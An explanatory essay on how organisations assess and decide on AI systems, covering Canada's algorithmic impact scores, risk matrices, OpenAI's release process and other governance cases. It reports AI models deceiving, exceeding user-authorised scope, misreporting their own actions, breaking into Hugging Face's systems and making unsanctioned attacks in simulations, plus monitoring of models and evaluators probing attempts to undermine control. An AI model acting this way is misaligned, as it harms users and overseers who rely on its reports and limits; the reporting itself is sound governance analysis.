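Some of the form's answers are doubtful. The Secretariat took a mitigation point for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but it released the form on 28 February, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, and did not expect to finish the assessment until April 2024. It also answered "no" when asked whether the system would use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates' voices, which it described elsewhere on the form as personal information.

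A "yes" would have added at least 6 points, judging by the weights on other forms from the same version: 4 for using personal information and 2 for using it in a decision about the person concerned. Recalculating the score with different answers shows how much depended on them:

| Change to the form | Raw score | Mitigation | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 37 | 28 (22%) | I |
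| No point for the unfinished privacy assessment | 33 | 36 | 33 (26%) | II |
| "Yes" to using personal information | 39 | 37 | 33 (26%) | II |
| Four effects on people rated "moderate" | 37 | 37 | 31 (25%) | I |

Changing either doubtful answer would have put the pilot in Level II. The Secretariat may have had reasons for both answers. An unfinished assessment arguably counts as one it had undertaken, and the software scores the words in an answer, not the candidate's name. Still, outsiders could reasonably have answered differently.

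The last row is more worrying. The Secretariat rated the effects on people's rights, equality and dignity, health, and economic interests as "little to no impact", which added 1 point each. Together, these four ratings added as many points as connecting to other IT systems did. Even if the Secretariat had rated all four as moderate, the pilot would have stayed at Level I.

The mitigation points have a similar imbalance. Questions about the audit trail earned 12 of the 37 points, while a documented process for testing data for bias earned 2. A good audit trail helps a candidate who challenges a result, but it doesn't make the result fairer.

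An outside reviewer might have questioned these answers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check a department's answers and confirm the impact level. But only projects at Level II or above need a review, so a department that underestimates a project's risks can avoid the check that could have caught the mistake.

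### Who bears the harm

The Secretariat justified its low rating for economic interests partly by arguing that the number of job openings stays the same whatever selection method it uses. It also assumed that many candidates already had jobs. The first point is true of candidates as a group, because one person's lost job goes to someone else. But a good candidate whom the software marks down still loses the job. Adding up gains and losses across candidates can hide a harm that falls entirely on one person.

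The current questionnaire does better on this. Departments must say which groups, if any, will be most negatively affected, and whether they have checked how the system performs for people of different ages, races, genders and disabilities. The answers are on the published form, but someone who sees only the level can't tell whether a system slightly inconveniences everybody or fails mostly for people with a speech impairment.

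A second document about the hiring pilot includes detail that a single score leaves out. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* lists nine risks, including inaccurate assessments, limited ways to seek redress, and discrimination on grounds such as disability or cultural differences. The Secretariat expected its safeguards, including checks by human resources staff, to reduce the privacy risks to a low or acceptable level. That conclusion may be compatible with Level I, but a decision owner would need to know which risks the safeguards are supposed to control.

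### What the department doesn't know

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the instructions tell it to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but incautious for risk questions, where not knowing whether a danger exists scores the same as knowing that it doesn't.

The 2025 questionnaire lets departments answer "unsure" to a few questions, such as whether bias in the training data could lead to discrimination, and asks them to explain why. The form therefore records the uncertainty, though a single total can't show it.

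A department could show how much the unknown risks might change its score by calculating the score twice, once with the lowest possible points for those risks and once with the highest. Suppose a project has 80 points from the questions the department can answer, and three unanswered questions could each add 0 to 4 points. Its score is between 80 and 92, or 47% to 54%, so it could be in Level II or Level III. The department should therefore find those three answers before choosing its safeguards. If the whole range were inside Level II, the missing answers wouldn't affect the level, though they might still matter for other reasons.

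### The reasons, and whose judgment it was

A rating adds the same number of points whether the reason for it is good or bad. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts old employment insurance claims so that staff can close those where a recalculation would change nothing and concentrate on the rest. The project's score of 30 points, 18 of them from questions about data, put it at Level I.

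The department rated the effects on rights and on equality and dignity as "little to no impact", and gave the same paragraph as its reason for both ratings. The paragraph explains that the department wants the model to reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload, but does not address claimants' rights.

For economic interests, the department did give a relevant reason. It reported that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and that in the worst case, the model classifies a claim as unchanged when the claimant is entitled to a higher benefit. It again chose "little to no impact". That may be fair if the amounts are small. Officers also check a random selection of claims and recalculate when a claimant asks, but claimants may not ask if they don't know they are owed money. A team could usefully discuss this, but would have no reason to if it saw only the 30 points.

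A total score also makes it unclear who is responsible for the judgment. If someone asks why the hiring pilot needed no outside review, the human resources staff can point to the score, and the people who designed the scoring can point to the staff's answers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter described quantification as a way for officials to make decisions without appearing to.

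The current form includes the central rights judgment as a yes-or-no question. A department that finds that its system performs differently for different people must say whether the differences are justified. This is a good question, but the form should also record who answered it.

### Why risk matrices can rank risks backwards

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a points total. A team rates how likely and how severe each harm is, then looks up the combination in a grid that rates the risk as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these grids can put risks in the wrong order.

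The problem is easiest to see in a grid with four cells. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk that is high on both is "high", one that is low on both is "low", and the rest are "medium". The actual size of the risk is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, which gives the average harm to expect:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
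|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

A team that followed the matrix would deal with B first, although A is more than twice as large.

The problem is worse if the likelihood and severity of each of a team's risks add up to 0.75, as they do for A and B. A "low" risk then has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected harm is more than 0.125. A "medium" risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected harm is less than 0.125. Every "medium" risk is therefore smaller than every "low" one, and the team would do better to choose at random.

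Real risks won't fit this pattern exactly, but serious harms are often rarer than mild ones, and a matrix is least reliable when that is true. Adding cells helps, but Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%.

Canada's tool adds points instead of using a matrix, but its levels are similarly coarse. A project with 44 points and one with 84 are both Level II. Adding ratings also assumes that the steps between them are equal. In the previous version, "little to no impact" was worth 1 point and "moderate impact" 2, so two negligible effects counted as much as one moderate one.

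Cox assumes that expected harm is the right measure. This is disputable for rights, since a 1% chance of wrongful imprisonment isn't obviously equivalent to a certain harm one hundredth as bad. Replacing the matrix with exact multiplication of probability and severity would fix the ranking errors but wouldn't answer that objection.

### Putting unlike things on one scale

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use "commensuration" to mean converting different qualities into a common measure, as prices and school grades do. Commensuration reduces a lot of information to something people can compare quickly. It also changes how they think about the things they compare, because differences in kind start to look like differences in amount, and whatever doesn't fit the scale is easy to ignore.

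Some people object to the scale itself. Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded land belonging to a Yavapai community. Officials tried to compare the options systematically, including their effects on the residents. Many Yavapai felt that no sum could compensate them, because the land was part of who they were.

An applicant who says that the company has no business penalising her for looking after a child is making a similar objection. If the team responds by raising its "equality" rating from 2 to 3, it records that she is unhappy but not what she objects to.

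A company with a limited budget still has to choose between testing for bias and improving security. If it won't compare the two openly, a manager will probably do so privately. Putting numbers on harms can also help people with little influence, because officials find it harder to ignore a harm that is already part of the calculation.

### The case for a formula

An organisation with 300 AI tools can't fully assess each one. A questionnaire that takes perhaps an hour per tool can identify the ones that need a lawyer, an engineer and a rights specialist. A rough score is good enough for this triage because it only determines how much scrutiny a tool gets. Canada uses its score this way. No level amounts to a rejection, and duties such as legal consultation, monitoring and giving people a way to challenge decisions apply at every level.

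A formula also gives the same score whenever the answers are the same. Experts are much less consistent, as the reviewers of synthetic biology projects showed.

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly about health and human behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argued that even a crude formula that gives every factor equal weight often works better than an expert's overall impression.

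These results are a good reason to distrust a committee that says it can judge by intuition which systems are risky. But the studies, like the Israeli army's, covered predictions that researchers could check later, and nobody can check a judgment about fairness that way. The evidence therefore supports using formulas to predict how often a tool will make mistakes much more than it supports using them to decide whether those mistakes are acceptable.

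A consistent formula doesn't ensure that departments answer the questions consistently either. One question on the previous form was whether the system would make decisions or assessments that require judgment or discretion. Public Services and Procurement Canada answered "yes" for its pay assistant, which mainly finds and summarises information for staff, and this added 4 points to the score. The Secretariat answered "no" for software that scores job interviews. The formula scored both answers correctly, but the two departments seem to have understood the question differently.

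Scores make systems easier to compare, as long as the scoring method stays the same. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the tool's designers have repeatedly re-evaluated it and updated its criteria. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another employment insurance system, a score of 27 meant Level II, while the claims-sorting model scored 30 and reached only Level I. The most likely explanation is that the two forms used different versions of the tool with different maximum scores. Anyone comparing systems should therefore check the percentage and the version as well as the points.

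The best argument for Canada's score may be that outsiders can examine the answers behind it. The Secretariat published every answer with its points, so the doubtful answers about the hiring pilot are easy to find. If it had instead published a memo saying that three experienced officials considered the risk low, outsiders could not have worked out which assumptions the conclusion depended on.

### Keeping the findings apart

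Some methods rate the risk to each right separately and don't add up the ratings. Mantelero developed one that the Catalan Data Protection Authority used for its own model in 2025. For each right, assessors judge the likelihood of harm from its probability and the number of people exposed. They judge severity from how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to overcome. They then combine likelihood and severity into a risk level for that right. A CV tool might be rated low risk for privacy and high risk for non-discrimination, and the low privacy rating would not reduce the non-discrimination rating.

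The method still uses matrices to combine the ratings for each right, so Cox's warnings apply to that step. It also needs care when a harm is serious but affects few people, because the small number can lower the rating.

Severity is often the hardest part to rate. *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, is devoted to it. In the CV case, losing one interview may matter little to someone with several other offers but a great deal to someone who has been looking for work since a career break. A single severity rating for "applicants" can't describe both, so the team should say whose situation it is rating.

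A profile goes further and keeps technical, legal and rights findings separate as well. The CV team's profile might look like this, with lawfulness as a gate:

| Matter | Finding | How sure the team is | Who is affected | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Doubtful unless a recruiter reads each application before rejecting it | Unsettled law | All rejected applicants | Lawyer |
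| Performance | Finds 75% of the applicants recruiters judged suitable | Tested only on old applications | Suitable applicants it misses | Engineer |
| Career breaks | Shortlists 45% of suitable applicants with long breaks and 83% of others | The gap is very unlikely to be chance | Mostly women | Engineer for the figures, rights specialist for the judgment |
| Explanation and review | None for rejected applicants | Certain | All rejected applicants | Rights specialist |

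A profile takes up half a page, and a decision owner can see what to fix and whom to ask. But a manager in a hurry may read only the row that suits them, or give career breaks a lot of weight in one case and very little in the next. The company can limit this by making the decision owner write down why a bad finding was acceptable. Profiles are also a slow way to sort 300 tools, because somebody has to read every profile.

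A company can use a score to decide which tools need a full assessment and a profile to reach the verdict. The score will work better with some rules that apply whatever the total. For example, every tool that helps to choose job applicants could go to the full team. If nobody can answer a question about risk, the answer should count as high risk until someone finds out. The company should also have an outsider check a random sample of the tools with low scores, because a tool that scored too low by mistake won't otherwise be checked again.

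## Who has the last word inside companies

The decision owner can overrule the assessment team even when the team's profile is clear and its verdict is careful. If the logistics company's team rejects the CV tool, the head of recruitment may be able to buy it anyway. At companies that build AI models, the decision owner is often the chief executive, who also answers for the company's revenue. OpenAI has published enough about its process for outsiders to follow a release decision from the first tests to the board.

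### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger.

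Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes further safeguards.

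OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot stall a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

This arrangement is useful because it makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision and prevents a divided committee from stopping a release by failing to finish its work. Committee members may also speak more freely if an objection doesn't automatically cancel a product.

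But the group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. West Midlands Police at least has to tell its committee when it departs from its advice. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but it doesn't specifically promise to disclose when leadership overrules the group.

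The board committee is a stronger check on paper. When the board set it up, its four leading members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he would have helped to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, OpenAI announced a new line-up without Altman, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaying a release is more useful than reversing it, because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot undo harm the model has already done.

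All of these bodies rely on staff to prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An advisory group can keep all its formal powers and still become less effective if fewer people are available to investigate its questions.

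### The first model at the Critical threshold

The framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the Critical threshold and expected to update the document before building one. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. OpenAI had also recently learned that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach happened before any release decision, so a committee that reviewed only finished products would have met too late to prevent it.

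OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra workloads also stayed paused until they met a new security standard, but those that already met it could continue.

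On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The company released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

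Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as having "specified" safeguards. The company had described new requirements for isolating and monitoring models, which may be enough. But the April 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards to compare them with, and the same leaders decide on both releases and changes to the framework. A team in this position should write down the standard before it assesses the model.

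One of the new safeguards gives staff more power to stop work than the advisory group has to stop a release. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Leadership, however, can go ahead with a release while the advisory group is still in doubt.

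### OpenAI's two definitions of serious harm

OpenAI has a second document, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. The two frameworks overlap, but they differ in what they count as serious:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
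|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own standard | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main subjects | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
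| Systems covered | New or updated systems that could plausibly cross a threshold, including some used only inside OpenAI | Models that meet legal definitions, mostly once OpenAI has released them to others |
| Changes | The advisory group recommends and leadership decides | The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to the board committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland |

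Suppose a model could help someone cause an explosion that kills 200 people. That harm is well below the scale in OpenAI's own standard but within the legal definition. OpenAI would have to assess the risk, and under the legal framework it could not release the model if the residual risk was above an acceptable level.

The practical gap may be smaller than the numerical one. The legal framework sorts models into three tiers, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat much of the wording of the High and Critical thresholds, so engineers will look for much the same capabilities under both documents. That saves work, but a model could pose the 200-death risk without reaching Tier 2, so someone still has to assess the risk of smaller disasters separately.

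OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The legal framework includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A model unusually good at misleading voters could therefore count as a legal risk without crossing a release threshold in either document.

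OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to an AI agent used only for the company's own research if the agent greatly speeds up that research. But the legal framework covers internal use in only some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The main protection is then a company policy that leadership can change.

Neither document explains what to do if the two lead to different answers. OpenAI describes the legal requirements as a baseline and its own standard as sometimes going further, so presumably both must be met.

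The lawyers have a clear role in keeping the legal framework up to date, and OpenAI promises continuing legal and compliance reviews. But for the details of who decides on a release, the framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive the final decision. In the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees the risks, because that company is legally the provider of the models there.

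Both documents leave out most of the CV team's concerns. A hiring tool could reject thousands of suitable women without coming close to meeting either definition. OpenAI handles less severe harms through other policies, and a company that buys its models can't treat a release decision as a judgment about discrimination.

### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

A legal opinion can also be misreported to the people who need it. In 2023, an earlier safety board at OpenAI reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, testified in 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department thought a new model didn't need the board's review, and that this was not true.

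The Wall Street Journal described the episode in March 2025 and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In its account, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. The account of Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at OpenAI, bears most directly on the dispute. The testimony doesn't establish that Altman meant to mislead Murati, since people can misremember or overstate what a lawyer told them, but an honest mistake could have had the same effect.

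The legal question here was whether the company's rules required a review. A wrong "no" would also have prevented the technical review. An exemption is therefore riskier than most legal advice, because the people who might notice a mistake never see the case.

Murati was senior enough to go to the lawyer directly, which a junior engineer might not have done. A company can make this less dependent on rank by requiring the lawyer to send the safety group any exemption in writing, with the facts it relies on. The lawyer for the CV team could do the same if a manager claimed that the tool was exempt from an impact assessment.

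OpenAI's current framework partly addresses the problem. When it is unclear whether a model needs review, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group only advises on most other questions, and it can decide this one only if somebody tells it about the model.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of safety tests. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

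*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. These technical findings matter for more than performance, because a user who can't rely on a model's report of its own actions may not discover that it exceeded its authorised scope.

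OpenAI had promoted Astra as a leading model for software engineering, science and professional work. In a composite score, those strengths might well have outweighed the alignment results, which concern whether a model behaves as people intend.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but the reports attribute it to OpenAI as a company. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated was supposed to decide after the advisory group made a recommendation. Leadership may have followed that recommendation, or acted before the group finished its work. An outsider would need to know what the group recommended to use the case as evidence of its influence.

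It is also unclear which rule the model failed. OpenAI sets High or Critical thresholds for three capabilities, and deception is not one of them. But when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, OpenAI can argue that the model is safe partly because it shows very few signs of deception. The test results would have weakened that argument.

Jackson (2026) thinks in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI was probably right to cancel the model, but that no private company should be the one to decide. Cancelling it the day before a developer conference was costly, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Other companies may respond to the same pressure by releasing a model they have doubts about. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough.

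The cancellation is some evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns. It doesn't show how often safety concerns prevail, because outsiders rarely hear about the ones leadership dismissed. Jackson also points to UK government tests in which GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A government regulator could have asked why one model met the standard for release and the next did not, but it would have needed the company's test results and enough specialists to understand them.

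Shelving a version does not end work on the underlying model. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model while it tried to correct the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. For a model with faults like these, safeguards during research matter as much as the release decision, because staff and automated systems continue to use it.

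### Who signs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said more clearly who signs off. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. Before going ahead, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

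Requiring a second signature is a useful check if the second person is prepared to refuse. But the officer works for the company, and the policy doesn't make release depend on the approval of the board or the trust. Informing them first at least lets them object while the company can still change its plans.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling a dangerous capability go to corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work.) A council that approves plans has more power than OpenAI's group. But the framework lists several possible councils and doesn't specify who sits on them or how they settle disagreements, so it is harder to tell who is responsible.

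None of these three processes, as published in 2025, requires a lawyer's separate sign-off before release. Lawyers may sit on the committees or review products elsewhere in the company, but the documents don't show whether a lawyer who thought a release was unlawful could stop it.

Staff outside the committees have a narrower way to object. Anthropic's 2025 policy let them report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with reports about the officer going to the board. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or how the company carries it out. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. These channels are better suited to someone who thinks the company broke a rule than to an engineer who accepts that everyone followed the process but thinks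 the remaining risk is too high.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

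OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation investigates an agreed subject and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The agreements also contain procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them. The team will examine training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and manipulation.

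Transluce's task is especially relevant to release decisions. The GPT-6.1 Astra case depended on such tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can only weigh the results it receives. If a test misses deception, the company can follow its process exactly and still release a deceptive model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Safety researchers made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling separate commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, and it could be true even if the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

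Some limits on publication are reasonable. A report that explains how to get around a safeguard could help attackers, and evaluators may see private information about users. But the company being examined shouldn't alone decide what counts as confidential. When new versions appear within weeks, a delayed report may also come out after the model it covers has been replaced.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This is a useful protection because, if Apollo finds no sign of sabotage, it can tell readers whether its evaluators had access to the records where sabotage would have appeared. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which helps it understand the systems but also gives it a reason to preserve the relationship.

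These evaluators' reports can give the advisory group better evidence and make it harder for leadership to ignore a problem, but the company still decides on the release.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Approval from more teams doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. In August 2025 Reuters published an investigation of Meta's internal content rules for its AI chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give some false medical information, and make some statements that demeaned people because of characteristics such as race. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

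Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed.

The approval list doesn't show what each person approved. A lawyer may have checked only whether the rules were legal, and an engineer only whether the company could apply them. The document was so long that some may have approved it without examining each example. Everyone could then have assumed somebody else had asked whether the rules were acceptable for children.

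Meta's reviewers came from the mix of professions this kind of review needs, and one was responsible for ethics. Their approval would have been more informative if each had signed a specific finding. A reviewer might have signed "The rules are lawful in these countries" but would have found it hard to sign "We can justify these conversations to parents." Meta removed the examples only after a reporter asked about them. Before that, it could also have shown them to people outside the company who work with children.

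### The Axon ethics board's vote on armed drones

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board with no power to stop a product. Still, when the board recommended in 2019 against putting face recognition on body cameras, Axon agreed.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. According to a statement that members published when they resigned, the proposal was for situations in which a drone might save a life by removing the need for an officer to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also discussed what controls the pilot would need and began preparing a public report.

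Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, little more than a week later, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected. Board members had urged Axon not to announce it. Many thought the company was exploiting the tragedy, and nine members resigned.

The board's vote alone had not been enough to stop the project, but Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused it within days of the announcement. Public criticism and the coming resignations probably both contributed, so it isn't possible to say how much influence the board had.

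The four members who supported the pilot had a serious argument, since a Taser is less likely to kill someone than a gun. But they had supported a limited police trial, and that support didn't automatically extend to drones in schools. Axon had changed both the use and the people it would affect, so the proposal should have gone back for a new review.

Axon could have given the board more influence without giving it a veto. It could have agreed not to announce a product until the board had published its report, and to answer the majority's objections at the same time. Customers, schools and the public would then have seen the arguments before the company committed to the plan.

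## Recording dissent and reopening the verdict

Unlike members of Axon's ethics board, most members of an assessment team can't explain their objections in public. If nobody writes the objections down, the people who run the system two years later won't know that anyone had doubts or what evidence would have settled them.

### What to write down

A usable record lists each finding separately, along with the evidence for it and who made it. It also includes a dissent record (a written account of who disagreed with the verdict, why, and how the others answered). The decision owner adds reasons for departing from any advice, and the team lists the events that should make it look at the system again.

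This invented record is for the version of the CV tool with a smaller penalty for career breaks, which shortlists 70% of suitable applicants with long breaks and 80% of the others:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Version 4.1, to sort external applications for office jobs |
| Technical finding (engineer) | Shortlists 156 of 200 suitable applicants: 28 of 40 with long career breaks and 128 of 160 without. Evidence: repeat test on 1,000 old applications |
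| Legal finding (lawyer) | Lawful if a recruiter reads each application before rejecting it, and probably unlawful otherwise. The company could probably justify the remaining gap. Evidence: written opinion of 12 January 2027 |
| Rights finding (rights specialist) | Not justified. Nobody has shown that the company needs to count career breaks. Evidence: interviews with nine past applicants |
| Verdict | Accept with conditions, by two votes to one. Before launch, recruiters must start reading every application, and rejected applicants must be able to get reasons and a review by someone outside recruitment |
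| Dissent | The rights specialist would send the tool back until the vendor has tested a version with no penalty. The engineer replied that recruiters will notice good applicants whom the tool misses. The specialist doubts it, because recruiters will see the tool's ranking first. Unresolved |
| Decision owner (head of recruitment) | Accepts the verdict, except that recruitment staff will handle reviews until 1 September 2027, because no other team has time before the spring hiring round |
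| Reopen if | The version or use changes; a quarterly sample of 200 rejected applications contains 18 or more suitable applicants; a court or regulator rules on a similar tool; a reviewer upholds a complaint. In any case by 1 March 2028 |

The decision owner can see that the vote went against the team's only rights specialist and that the objection is still open. The head of recruitment's reason includes a date, so someone can check in September whether the reviews have moved. The West Midlands committee, by contrast, has no systematic record of whether the police followed its advice.

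Recording names can make people cautious about dissenting, and a small team can't hide who objected anyway. Members may also dissent mainly to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. Asking each dissenter which finding they dispute and what would change their mind makes empty objections easier to spot.

### The data protection officer's advice

EU data protection law comes close to requiring this kind of record for one adviser. Under Article 35(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation, a controller that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice when carrying out an impact assessment. Under Article 39(1)(c), the officer must give that advice on request and monitor how the controller carries out the assessment. Article 38(3) bars the controller from telling the officer how to do the job, or from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer reports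 directly to the highest level of management.

The regulation doesn't specify what a controller must do if it rejects the advice. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers* (2017) that the controller should "specifically justify in writing" why it did not take the advice into account. This is guidance, so failing to record reasons is not automatically a breach. But Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to show that they comply with the regulation's main principles, which is harder without written reasons.

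Article 36 requires consulting the regulator when a high residual risk remains. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

The weakness is that controllers rate their own residual risk, so a company that thinks highly of its safeguards may never consult the regulator. Skipping that consultation is riskier if the officer has objected in writing, because the regulator may read the objection later. These articles give the engineer and the rights specialist no equivalent protection, but a company can choose to answer their advice in writing too.

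### STREAM's invented example of a split team

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what AI companies' published reports should say about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues set after consulting 23 experts.

Under one criterion, the company must at least state whether any notable disagreements or uncertainties arose. For full credit, it must also summarise them and explain how it dealt with them, for example by asking independent experts or telling senior leaders before the release decision. A company with no disagreements must say so and explain how it would have handled one.

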